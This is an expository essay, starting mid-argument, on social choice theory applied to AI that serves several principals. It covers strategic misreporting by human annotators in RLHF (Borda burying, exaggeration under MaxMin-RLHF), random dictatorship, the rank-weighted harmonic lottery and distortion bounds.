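Even when everyone demonstrates their favourite, the AI may not learn which option is the best compromise. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two principals and three options. One principal values the options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither principal demonstrates it. The AI would have seen the same demonstrations if the values had been 1, 0 and 0 for the first principal and 0, 0 and 1 for the second, in which case the middle option would have been worthless to both.

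More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. In the first case, an AI that picks either person's favourite loses 0.2 in social welfare every time it acts, however often the two have shown what they like best. The July paper proves a general version of this and contrasts it with the single-principal case, where a perfectly consistent person reveals the best option right away. Both 2020 papers propose a mechanism that gets people to reveal their whole ranking and then chooses by a lottery weighted by rank.

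A large β can also discourage useful departures from honest behaviour. In the paperclip example, the person gave up 0.02 on their own two items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. If their own items had mattered more than 205 times as much as the robot's, the loss would have outweighed the gain, and they would have made two staples. A person can still teach the AI when they lose nothing by doing so. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study tasks with one person in which several actions look equally good for the task itself. An AI that assumes only that the person behaves efficiently can't learn their goal beyond a certain point, but the person can reveal it by deliberately choosing the most informative of these actions. With several principals, someone with tied favourites can likewise choose the one that helps them most against the other principals.

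The objective also assumes that people want the same things from their own work as from the AI's. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would not have turned racist if it had learned from people's work accounts, because people face consequences for profanity there. That's plausible, but those consequences would have discouraged everyone from posting offensive things, including people who sincerely wanted an offensive chatbot. The AI would have learned to be polite without learning what those people wanted from it.

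Roytburg (2026) reported in April that Meta was installing software on US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training. A memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) told employees that they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work". Employees who do their jobs badly to mislead the AI risk their careers, which should discourage dishonest demonstrations. But the recordings show how people do the work their employer pays them for, which may differ from what they want AI agents to do.

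Recording real work also causes problems. Meta paused its employee tracking programme in June because staff throughout the company could see sensitive data it had collected, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (Washenko, 2026). Employees had also protested against the programme, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026).

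### The weight falls as the AI does more

People may also differ in how much their demonstrations matter to them, and a designer can't observe anyone's β directly. Someone with little at stake in the work still loses little by lying, and if the others are honest because they would lose more, the effect of that lie is easier to predict. A designer who relies on the average β could therefore give the most influence to the people who care least about the work.

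The biggest difficulty is that β falls as the AI does more. If each person gives one demonstration and the AI then acts 1,000 times on their behalf, β is 0.001. In the three-voter example, that leaves the share of the simplex where a voter can gain by lying at almost exactly a third. To keep β above 2.5, as the holiday example requires, each person would have to give more than 2,500 demonstrations for every 1,000 times the AI acts, so the AI would save them very little work.

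Impatience slows this decline, because impatient people give less weight to what the AI will do much later. If each run matters 10% less to someone than the one before, all future runs together matter at most ten times as much as the first. One demonstration that matters as much as the first run then keeps β at 0.1 or above, however long the AI operates. That's still well below 2.5, and relying on impatience gives no protection against people who care about the long run.

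## Incentives to misreport when language models learn from preference labels

An annotator who compares two answers from a language model usually loses nothing by marking the worse one as better. In the terms of the previous section, the weight β on the feedback itself is close to zero, so nothing offsets what the annotator might gain from a false label. The possible gain depends on how developers turn labels into a model's behaviour.

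### The reward model as a voting rule

Most developers fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer y a reward r(y). The probability that an annotator prefers y to another answer z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when y's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Developers choose the rewards that make the collected labels most probable.

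Fitting the reward model gives each answer a single reward, even if annotators want different things. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of what that reward measures. Suppose the reward model can give each answer any reward, and we know the exact share of annotators, P(y ≻ z), who prefer y to z for every pair of candidate answers. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y ≻ z) over all the answers z that y might be compared with, counting a comparison of y with itself as a tie.

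If we raise r(y) slightly, the logarithm of the labels' probability changes in proportion to the average over z of P(y ≻ z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the best rewards this average is zero for every y, so

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The predicted win rate of each answer matches its actual win rate, similar to how the learned feature counts in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning match the average of the demonstrations.

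The equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the ranking result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Their version adds a small penalty on large rewards, because otherwise an answer that wins or loses every comparison would have no finite best reward.

Real reward models only approximate this. Annotators compare a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and the model scores every answer with the same parameters, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of other answers. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model ranks an answer above one that every annotator prefers.

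### Burying a rival answer

An AI that gives the answer with the highest Borda score is a deterministic mechanism with no dictator. If there are three or more answers, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem therefore implies that an annotator can sometimes gain by lying. Annotators can work out how to lie from the Borda result. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, A, C. For each answer, the table adds up the shares of annotators who prefer it to each of the other two.

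| What the annotators report | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0 |
| The minority reports B, C, A | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| The minority reports B, C, A and the majority A, C, B | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If everyone is honest, A wins. The minority can make B win by lying about one comparison, claiming to prefer C to A. B's fitted reward is then 0.53 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, although 55% of the labels on that pair favour A.

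Only 11 of the 45 minority annotators, out of 100 in total, need to lie, because each lie lowers A's total by 0.01. If the majority retaliates by burying B in the same way, A wins again, but C, which everybody likes least, comes second.

A small group has a better chance when annotators also compare many poor answers, and a language model can generate as many of these as people are willing to label. With C as the only poor answer, the lie works for any minority larger than a third. If everyone considers k answers worse than A and B, the minority can rank all k above A, and it wins if its share is larger than 1/(k + 2). With four poor answers, any minority larger than a sixth can win.

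Siththaranjan and colleagues infer that annotators whose labels train a language model can have a reason to misreport their preferences, since voters under Borda's system can. They treat an annotator's identity as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the labels but that the reward model never receives.

In their main illustration of hidden context, everyone gives honest feedback. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly have high incomes. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority a little but harms the poorer students a lot. If poorer students were 20% of the customers and the comparisons included four useless answers, those students could get the grant information back by ranking the majority's favourite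 answer last. The lie would probably raise social welfare, because honest labels don't record how much more the minority cares.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This unintentionally changes the voting rule to Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head majority wins. The minority's lie then fails because 55% still prefer A to each rival. But Copeland's method isn't strategyproof either, and the simple procedure of Bartholdi and colleagues finds lies that succeed against it in other groups.

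### Exaggeration when the system models each annotator separately

Because preference labels don't record how much people care, researchers have developed methods that estimate separate reward functions for different annotators and then combine them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two of these methods are not strategyproof. They are Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of the annotators' total reward, and MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

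Kleine Buening and colleagues model each answer as a list of features and an annotator's reward as a weighted sum of those features. Annotators label a fixed set of pairs of answers, using either their true weights or others they have chosen. The researchers assume there are enough labels to learn the reported weights exactly, so a lack of data doesn't cause the problem.

Their first example has two annotators and two answers. Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has features (3/4, 0).

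| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2, true weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Annotator 1 has no opinion about the second feature but pretends to dislike it. The system then picks b, and annotator 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Annotator 2 gets nothing, and true social welfare falls from 1 to 0.75. As in the holiday example, the lie works because the system adds up how strongly people feel. With only two answers, a simple vote would be strategyproof.

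Annotators can express their weights through how often they choose each answer, even though they can't enter them directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest annotator 1 prefers b to a by 0.25 and picks it 56% of the time. To report the false weights, which give a gap of 0.75, annotator 1 has to pick b 68% of the time. The system infers a stronger preference from this greater consistency.

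This misreport would still work if everyone's weights were rescaled to the same length so that nobody could claim to care more than anyone else. The false weights would become (0.71, −0.71), and b would still win, by 0.53 to 0.50.

MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to maximise the reward of the worst-off annotator, has the same weakness. Suppose the two answers and annotator 1's weights stay the same, but annotator 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2). Answer a is worth 0.5 to both annotators, while b is worth 0.75 to annotator 1 and 0.375 to annotator 2, so the system should choose a. If annotator 1 again reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to annotator 1 and the system chooses b. The lie raises the annotators' total reward from 1 to 1.125 but lowers the worst-off annotator's reward from 0.5 to 0.375.

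Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that one annotator can ruin the outcome for everyone else by overstating a feature that nobody cares about. We can put numbers on their construction, with eleven annotators and a limit of 1 on the length of anyone's weights:

- Answer a has 0.9999 of the first feature and nothing else. Answer b has 0.01 of the second feature and 0.99995 of the third.
- Annotator 1 has a weight of 1 on the second feature. The other ten each have a weight of 0.1 on the first. Nobody has any weight on the third.

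If everyone is honest, a is worth 0.9999 in total and b is worth 0.01, so Pessimistic Social Welfare picks a, which gives annotator 1 nothing. If annotator 1 instead reports a weight of 1 on the third feature and 0 on the others, b appears to be worth 0.99995 and narrowly wins. Annotator 1 gains 0.01, and social welfare falls by about 99%. If b has even less of the second feature, the loss gets closer to 100%.

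This example depends on the other ten annotators having weights so far below the limit that one person at the limit counts as much as all ten together. Rescaling would stop this particular lie from working, because the ten would then outweigh annotator 1 by about ten to one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based method that nearly removes the incentive to lie. They also prove that full strategyproofness can reduce social welfare to 1/k of the best achievable when there are k annotators.

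### A limiting case in which honest labels are best

Standard RLHF pools all the labels without tracking who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooling them this way can be strategyproof, which seems to contradict both the Borda lie and the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

In their analysis, each query has two possible answers, and the trained model picks between them with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The model receives the same mix of queries after training as the annotators did. The balance behind the Borda result then implies that, on average, the model serves each principal exactly as well as a procedure that draws one of the query's annotators at random and gives the answer that person chooses.

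Suppose that annotators always choose the answer they prefer. Each label's only effect is then to make the chosen answer more likely for that query, so no annotator has a reason to choose the answer they like less. If each annotator's share of the labels is also the same for every query, the model is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery with fixed chances picks one principal, who gets what they most want.

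The example with A, B and C shows how much this depends on how the model answers. Suppose members of the minority value B at 1, A at 0.6 and C at 0. The table shows how much a member of the minority values the model's answers on average when the minority is honest and when it buries A. The majority is honest in both cases.

| How the model answers | Minority honest | Minority buries A |
|---|---|---|
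| Picks from one pair at a time, in proportion to the labels | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Picks from all three, mild optimisation (s = 1) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Picks from all three, stronger optimisation (s = 2) | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Always gives the answer with the highest reward | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the model is given each of the three pairs equally often, as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume. A false label in favour of C makes the model choose C more often when the alternative is A, and the minority loses more from this than it gains from the false label.

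In the other rows, the model chooses among all three answers at once, which is closer to what a chatbot does when it writes its own answer. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(s · reward), and s is larger when the penalty for departing from the original model is weaker. The table assumes that the original model gives A, B and C equal probabilities. The lie starts to benefit the person who tells it when s reaches about 1.2. Without any penalty, the model always gives the answer with the highest Borda score.

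So pooling labels doesn't protect a system that optimises strongly for the top-scoring answer. The assumption that the annotators' queries match the model's choices also matters. If annotators compare A with C but the model never has to choose between just those two, a false label on that pair doesn't directly harm the person who gives it. When the queries match, annotators have a stake in each label, as a taxi driver has a stake in the route they demonstrate.

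### Labels with mistakes

The assumption of error-free labels explains most of the difference from Kleine Buening and colleagues. In their model, an honest annotator chooses between two answers at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and so picks the worse one fairly often when they are close in quality.

In the example with two answers, an honest annotator 1 picks b 56% of the time and an honest annotator 2 picks it 38% of the time. If they provide equal numbers of labels and the model answers in proportion, it gives b 47% of the time, which is worth 0.62 to annotator 1. If annotator 1 picks b every time, the model gives it 69% of the time, which is worth 0.67. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating in this way always benefits an annotator when labels are noisy, and that exaggerating more is always better, so there is no best report.

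Yet an annotator who always picks the answer they prefer gives no false labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues count this annotator as dishonest only because their formal model includes the rate of mistakes in what an annotator reports. They chose this definition deliberately and don't let annotators change individual labels after the random draw, because that would blur the line between manipulating the system and correcting mistakes.

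The choice of definition affects welfare because mistakes in the labels carry information about how strongly people feel. People choose more consistently when they care more, so the system can infer something about the strength of their preferences from noisy labels. If everyone becomes perfectly consistent, the incentive to exaggerate disappears, but a slight preference then counts as much as a strong one.

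Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that the difference between pooled RLHF and a random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as annotators become more decisive. An annotator who prefers one answer by 3 units picks the other about 5% of the time, which leaves little room for exaggeration. Annotator 1, who prefers one answer by only 0.25 units, picks the other 44% of the time. The bound on the difference between the two methods depends on each annotator's least decisive comparison, so a few close calls are enough to weaken it.

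Pooling does limit the damage that one person can do. In the example with eleven annotators, annotator 1 truly prefers b, so their honest labels already favour it if they contain no errors. If everyone labels equally often, the model gives b one time in eleven, and annotator 1 can't change this by pretending to care about the third feature. Social welfare is about 0.91, compared with 0.01 after the lie under Pessimistic Social Welfare.

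### Tay and the evidence from practice

A random dictatorship is strategyproof only if nobody can change their own chance of being drawn. In pooled RLHF, that chance depends on the share of labels a person provides. A company that hires annotators can set how many labels each one provides. But if a company learns from whatever its users send and doesn't limit how much each user counts, someone who sends ten times as many labels as another user has ten times the influence, even if every label is honest.

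In 2016, pranksters taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks. In their December 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues divide this failure into three problems. First, Tay learned from people who knew they were training it, rather than from conversations people were having for their own reasons. Second, its creators wanted it to talk like a normal person, while its users mainly wanted entertainment. Third, the users disagreed, because only some of them wanted offensive entertainment.

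In the second problem, the developer is also a principal, because it wants something from the model too. The examples with annotators leave this out. Tay might have learned to be entertaining rather than normal even if every user had been sincere. Fickinger and colleagues propose costly demonstrations to address how extreme the pranksters' messages were, not how many there were.

Tay doesn't establish that annotators give false labels, because the pranksters wrote messages for it to learn from and didn't compare pairs of answers.

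Research on annotators' incentives relies mostly on models of behaviour rather than observed cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to misreport from a known weakness of Borda's system. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the possibility that annotators misreport to reinforce narratives they favour. Wojtowicz and colleagues use real choices, including those of 2,387 people who compared language model responses, but they treat the choices as sincere when estimating everyone's preferences from them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic, ideologically motivated and inattentive annotators as reasons to design feedback collection carefully.

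The music player experiment by Cen and colleagues comes closer to showing this behaviour. Its participants adjusted their likes and dislikes to suit the algorithm, but they weren't competing with anyone else, so the experiment doesn't show that people would lie to defeat somebody else's preferences.

A developer can rarely tell from labels alone that an annotator is lying, because an annotator who pretends to rank the answers B, C, A gives the same labels as one who really does. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that estimates a range of scores for each answer, which helps to detect disagreement hidden in the data. They tested it on labels that Anthropic had collected by telling some annotators to prefer helpful answers and others to prefer harmless ones. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels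 and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two sets were combined. A developer could use such a drop to find the questions on which annotators conflict, but not to identify which annotators are sincere.

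## Fixed priority, lotteries and the welfare cost of honesty

A developer who wants honest labels can let one principal decide, which the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem allows. This arrangement, called a dictatorship, can leave the other people the agent serves with more say than its name suggests.

### One principal decides and the others fill in the rest

Suppose an agent books dinner for two people and can choose Thai or Italian food, at seven or eight o'clock. Principal 1 wants Thai food and doesn't care about the time. Principal 2 prefers Italian and wants to eat early. Principal 1 comes first, so the agent can book Thai food and then let principal 2 choose seven o'clock.

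Economists call this rule serial dictatorship. The principal with the highest priority narrows the list to their favourites, then each principal in turn narrows what remains. The rule is strategyproof because the list that reaches each principal depends only on the reports of those above them. A principal can't add to that list by lying, and reporting honestly keeps the options they like best.

Lower-ranked principals affect the outcome only when everyone above them is exactly indifferent. Suppose principal 1 values Thai food at 1 if dinner is at eight and 0.99 if it is at seven, while principal 2 values it at 0 at eight and 0.6 at seven. The agent books eight o'clock, for a total value of 1 instead of 1.59. Principal 1 could agree to seven out of kindness, but the rule gives them no incentive to.

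AI companies also publish priority orders. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers, who build products on the models, then instructions from users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the most weight to Anthropic, then to operators (its term for those who build products on Claude), then to users. Anthropic explains this order by the parties' different roles and responsibilities, and neither company derives its order from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

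Both orders resemble serial dictatorship in that users decide what the others leave open. If a developer restricts a chatbot to cooking, the user still chooses the recipe. But the companies rank instructions rather than preferences. If a developer would slightly prefer short answers but never mentions length, the user decides the length, whereas a true serial dictatorship would give the developer short answers.

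Anthropic's priority order also has exceptions. An operator can limit what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests. For instance, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. Such protections create no reason to lie if they are the same whatever anyone reports. They then only shorten the list of possible outcomes, and a serial dictatorship over the shorter list is still strategyproof.

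Other features of these documents fit the model less well. In both, the AI is supposed to judge what people probably mean and consider context. If a user who claims to be a nurse gets franker answers about overdoses, other users may gain by falsely claiming to be nurses. This is a lie about facts, and ranking users below developers doesn't prevent it. A priority order between roles also doesn't help when a thousand users of the same rank disagree about how one AI should behave.

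### What chance adds

Drawing lots is one way to treat equals equally. In 1977, Gibbard studied mechanisms that take in rankings and return a lottery over the outcomes. People compare lotteries by expected utility, so a person's true ranking now has to be their best report for every set of utilities that fits it.

Gibbard's theorem, as stated in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), is that any such strategyproof mechanism is a probability mixture of unilateral mechanisms, which respond to only one person's report, and duples, which can produce only two outcomes. The mechanism therefore works as if someone drew one of these simpler mechanisms from a fixed list, with chances set beforehand.

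Random dictatorship, which draws one principal by lot with fixed chances, is a mixture of unilateral mechanisms. If you are drawn, an honest report gets you your favourite, and if someone else is drawn, your report makes no difference. You therefore never gain by lying, whatever the others report and however strongly you feel.

A mixture of duples can also involve everybody. For example, the agent could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) finds that, among strategyproof mechanisms, random dictatorship does best when the goal is to choose an option that many people rank first, and majority votes between two options do best when the goal is to avoid options that many people rank last.

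If we also require that a shared favourite always wins, only random dictatorships remain. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) gives this as Gibbard's characterisation, and it follows quickly from the mixture theorem when there are at least three outcomes. Suppose everyone ranks x first. Then every mechanism in the mixture must return x. No duple can do this for every x, because a duple chooses between only two outcomes, so the mixture contains no duples. A unilateral mechanism sees only one person's ranking, so if it returns x when everyone ranks x first, it must also return x whenever that person does, which makes it a dictatorship.

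Gibbard's 1978 theorem extends the result to mechanisms in which people can take any kind of action, including reporting how strongly they feel. The building blocks are again unilateral mechanisms and duples, but a unilateral mechanism may now offer its one person a menu of lotteries. For example, it could offer principal 1 either b for certain or a coin toss between a and c. Someone who values a, b and c at 1, 0.6 and 0 takes b, while someone with the same ranking who values b at 0.4 takes the coin toss. A strategyproof mechanism that uses chance can therefore respond to the strength of a preference, which a deterministic one can't.

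The 1978 theorem covers only versatile strategies, and so does the July paper's Theorem 3, which relies on it. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that nobody has yet explicitly described all the strategyproof mechanisms for people who compare lotteries by expected utility.

### When the person drawn has several favourites

If the person drawn by lot is indifferent between several favourites, the agent can draw a second person to choose among them, then a third, and so on. This is serial dictatorship in a random order. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, notes that this method is still strategyproof and never picks an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

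But the lottery as a whole can still be wasteful. Suppose four people have these preferences:

| Person | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and c equally, then b, then d |
| 2 | b and d equally, then a, then c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

The outcome is c if person 1 comes first and person 4 second, and d if person 2 comes first and person 3 second. Each of these has a chance of 1/12, and a and b each have a chance of 5/12. Yet all four people would be better off with a coin toss between a and b. The coin toss amounts to replacing c with a and d with b, and persons 1 and 2 each gain from one of these changes and don't lose from the other. It also amounts to replacing c with b and d with a, and persons 3 and 4 gain from both changes.

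Brandl proved that a mechanism that agrees with random dictatorship when there are no ties cannot both avoid this kind of waste and satisfy even a much weaker form of strategyproofness.

### A lottery weighted by rank

Random dictatorship uses only each person's first choice. In the holiday example, it picks a or c by coin toss and never the compromise, b, so expected social welfare is 1.1. This is the same result as when both principals exaggerated, even though they are now honest.

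The rank-weighted lottery in the two 2020 papers uses each person's whole ranking. In the December version by Fickinger and colleagues, there are M options and up to M rounds. In each round, every person chooses an option. The AI carries out the choice only if that person hasn't chosen that option before, so an impatient person starts with their favourite and works down. An option earns 1 point from a person who chooses it first, 1/2 if they choose it second, 1/3 if they choose it third, and so on.

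After each of the M rounds, there is a chance of 1 − 2^(−1/M) that the AI stops and picks an option uniformly at random, so the chance that it stops early at some point is exactly one half. If it never stops early, it picks an option with probability proportional to its points, which are the sum of 1/rank.

The final lottery gives nobody a reason to lie. If you prefer x to y but rank y higher, swapping them moves some probability from y to x and changes nothing else, so you gain. You can keep making such swaps until your report matches your true ranking.

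This lottery fits Gibbard's theorem without being a random dictatorship. We can produce the same chances by drawing a person and then drawing a position in that person's ranking, with first place most likely. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) describes a family of lotteries this way. Each one is a mixture of unilateral mechanisms, because the outcome depends only on the ranking of the person drawn. The uniform draw ignores everybody's report, so it also counts as unilateral.

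In the holiday example, the lottery picks b 30% of the time, which raises expected social welfare from 1.1 to 1.16. But an option that everyone ranks first is no longer certain to win. It wins only 44% of the time with three options and 21% with eleven. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) uses a similar case, in which everyone cares only about the same option, to show that the lottery's share of the best achievable welfare can shrink towards zero as options are added. It also proves that the lottery never does worse than random dictatorship by more than a factor that grows with the logarithm of M.

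### How much welfare the lottery guarantees

The usual measure of such losses is distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable social welfare and the welfare a mechanism delivers. A distortion of 5 means that the mechanism always delivers at least a fifth of the best achievable welfare. The July paper by Fickinger and colleagues assumes that each person's utilities are at least zero and sum to 1. Both papers give the lottery a distortion of order √(M log M).

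This bound has a short derivation. Let N be the number of people, x the best option, W its total utility, and H the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, which grows like the logarithm of M.

If you rank x in place r, you like at least r options as much as x, counting x itself. Your utilities sum to 1, so x can be worth at most 1/r to you, which is exactly the number of points you give it. The total points for x are therefore at least W. Everyone's points together come to NH, so the weighted draw picks x with a probability of at least W/(NH), which contributes at least W²/(NH) to expected welfare. The uniform draw gives N/M, because all the utilities together sum to N and each option has a chance of 1/M. The lottery uses each draw half the time, so

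expected welfare ≥ ½ · [W²/(NH) + N/M] ≥ W/√(MH).

The last step uses the fact that the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product. The distortion is therefore at most √(MH), or about 2.3 for three options and 5.8 for eleven. When W is small, the weighted draw rarely selects x, and the uniform draw provides the welfare.

Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, call this lottery the harmonic rule and list what other mechanisms can achieve when utilities sum to 1. No strategyproof mechanism that uses rankings can have distortion of lower order than √(M log M). Without the requirement of strategyproofness, the best possible order is √M, which their own rule achieves. Requiring honesty therefore increases worst-case distortion by a factor of only about √(log M), and most of the loss comes from not knowing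 how strongly people feel. Ruling out chance increases distortion far more, since even the best deterministic rule based on rankings has distortion of order M².

Collecting utilities instead of rankings may not help much if honesty has to be a dominant strategy. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), research on choosing several winners and on dividing budgets found that the best strategyproof lotteries essentially use rankings alone.

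Ebadian and colleagues note that without the assumption that each person's utilities sum to 1, every rule based on rankings has a distortion of at least order M, and picking an option at random, ignoring the rankings, does about as well as any of them. The assumption is also debatable, because it gives someone whose life depends on the decision no more weight than someone who barely cares, and gives someone who likes many of the options less weight on each of them.

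### Why strategyproof training can lose all but 1/k of welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a bleaker result for language models trained on preference labels. With k annotators, a strategyproof training method may deliver only 1/k of the best achievable welfare, however many labels it collects. They prove this by recasting an election as a training problem.

We can turn any election with m options and k voters into a training problem by making each option an answer the model can give and each voter an annotator. Each answer has its own feature, so an annotator's weights can express any utilities. An annotator values their first choice at 1, their second at 1 − δ, and their jth choice at δ(m − j) for j ≥ 3, where δ is tiny. The first two choices are worth almost the same, and the rest almost nothing. We train the model on honest labels and declare its answer the winner. If the training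 method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule, because each annotator's utilities put the options in the same order as the voter's ranking.

If the voting rule is deterministic, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that it either has a dictator or can produce at most two outcomes.

Suppose annotator 1 is the dictator and ranks a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The model answers a, which gives a total welfare of 1. Answer b would have given almost k, so the model achieves about 1/k of the best possible welfare.

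If the model can give only two answers, there are at least four options, and everyone ranks two of the other options at the top, then both possible answers are worth almost nothing to anybody. The model then delivers even less than 1/k.

The proof for methods that use chance relies on a case like this one, with ten people. Each has a private favourite, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and they all value a common compromise at 0.99. Choosing the compromise gives everyone 0.99. Random dictatorship never chooses it, because it picks the favourite of one person drawn at random. Each person gets 1 if they are drawn and 0 otherwise, which is 0.1 on average.

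Duples can't give every possible compromise a good chance of winning when there are many of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues use K candidates for the shared second choice. Each duple can select at most two of them, so at least one candidate has a chance of no more than 2/K of winning through the duples. The proof uses that candidate as the compromise.

But this part of the proof has a gap, because it treats every strategyproof lottery as a mixture of dictatorships and duples, whereas Gibbard's theorem allows any unilateral mechanism in place of a dictatorship. For example, the agent could draw a person at random and then toss a coin between that person's top two choices. Nobody gains by lying, since naming any other pair can only make the coin toss worse for them. In the ten-person case, this mechanism chooses the compromise half the time. The table compares it with the other mechanisms.

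| Mechanism | Average utility per person |
|---|---|
| Highest total of reported utilities, everyone honest (not strategyproof) | 0.99 |
| One fixed dictator | 0.10 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.10 |
| Lottery weighted by rank | 0.21 |
| Majority vote between two options drawn at random | 0.26 |
| Coin toss between a random person's top two | 0.55 |

The limit of 1/k is still correct, and we can derive it without Gibbard's theorem. Suppose k annotators each have a different favourite, which they value at 1, and value everything else at close to 0. The probabilities of choosing the k favourites can't add up to more than 1, so at least one annotator, whom we'll call Ana, gets her favourite with probability at most 1/k.

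Dividing everyone else's utilities by a million doesn't change which lotteries they prefer, because each person's utilities all shrink in the same proportion. If the method gave them a better or worse lottery because of the change, they would have a reason to lie about how much they care. Except in exact ties, a strategyproof method must therefore return the same lottery. But nearly all the welfare at stake is now Ana's, and she gets only about 1/k of it.

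Random dictatorship with equal chances always reaches this limit if no utility is negative, because everyone gets their favourite with probability at least 1/k and no outcome can give a person more than their favourite does. A fixed dictatorship doesn't guarantee this, because the dictator may be one of the people who hardly care.

### How both bounds can hold

The lottery weighted by rank guarantees a share of the best possible total welfare that depends on the number of options, not the number of people. With three options and a thousand people, that share is at least 43%, far more than a thousandth. This doesn't contradict the limit of 1/k.

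The 1/k limit on strategyproof methods can apply only when there are at least k options, as there are when each of the k people has a different favourite. This is because an agent that picks uniformly at random among M options gets, on average, at least 1/M of the best achievable welfare, however many people it serves, as long as no utility is negative.

The lottery's guarantee also requires each person's utilities to sum to 1, which rules out dividing some people's utilities by a million. Kleine Buening and colleagues only put an upper limit on the length of each annotator's weight vector, so their model allows some people to care far less than others.

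Equal stakes don't always help, however. Suppose each of the ten people has 99 private options that they like very slightly more than the compromise, for 991 options in all. A strategyproof lottery that uses rankings is a mixture of unilateral mechanisms and duples. If it treats all options alike, the unilateral part amounts to drawing a person and then a position in that person's ranking, with lower positions never more likely than higher ones. Everyone ranks the compromise hundredth, so this part picks it at most 1% of the time. The duples pick it even less often, because a pair drawn from 991 options rarely includes it. Average welfare is therefore again close to a tenth of the best possible. This is consistent with the lottery's bound, which is only about 1/86 with 991 options.

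The welfare loss depends heavily on how many serious options the agent has. A language model can write a huge number of different answers, so guarantees that weaken as the number of options, M, grows are less useful unless the developer first narrows the answers to a short list without using people's reports.

### Building a random dictatorship into one model

Gibbard objected in 1973 that choosing by a random ballot leaves too much to chance. This is a serious problem for a single important decision, but an AI system usually answers many queries and can make a new draw for each. Someone with a 1% chance in each draw then gets their way on about 1% of the queries, instead of having a 1% chance of deciding all of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their model, everyone's expected welfare is the same either way.

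One way to build this is to train a separate model for each person and pick one at random each time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can do the same job, because a language model already answers with some randomness. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two answers and 30% prefer the second. If the model's reward for the first answer is 0.85 higher than for the second, it gives the first answer 70% of the time, as picking a person at random would.

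With many queries, one set of parameters can match the lottery's average effect on the features people care about, even when it can't match the shares on each query. In this model, only that average effect matters for anyone's welfare. In some cases an exact match would require infinitely large parameters, but the developer can get as close to it as they like. The result also assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the developer knows which queries the model will receive.

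The worst-case welfare loss of a random dictatorship is unbounded in this model. This is consistent with the guarantee of 1/k because the two results define zero welfare differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to choosing between the two answers at random, so it can be negative.

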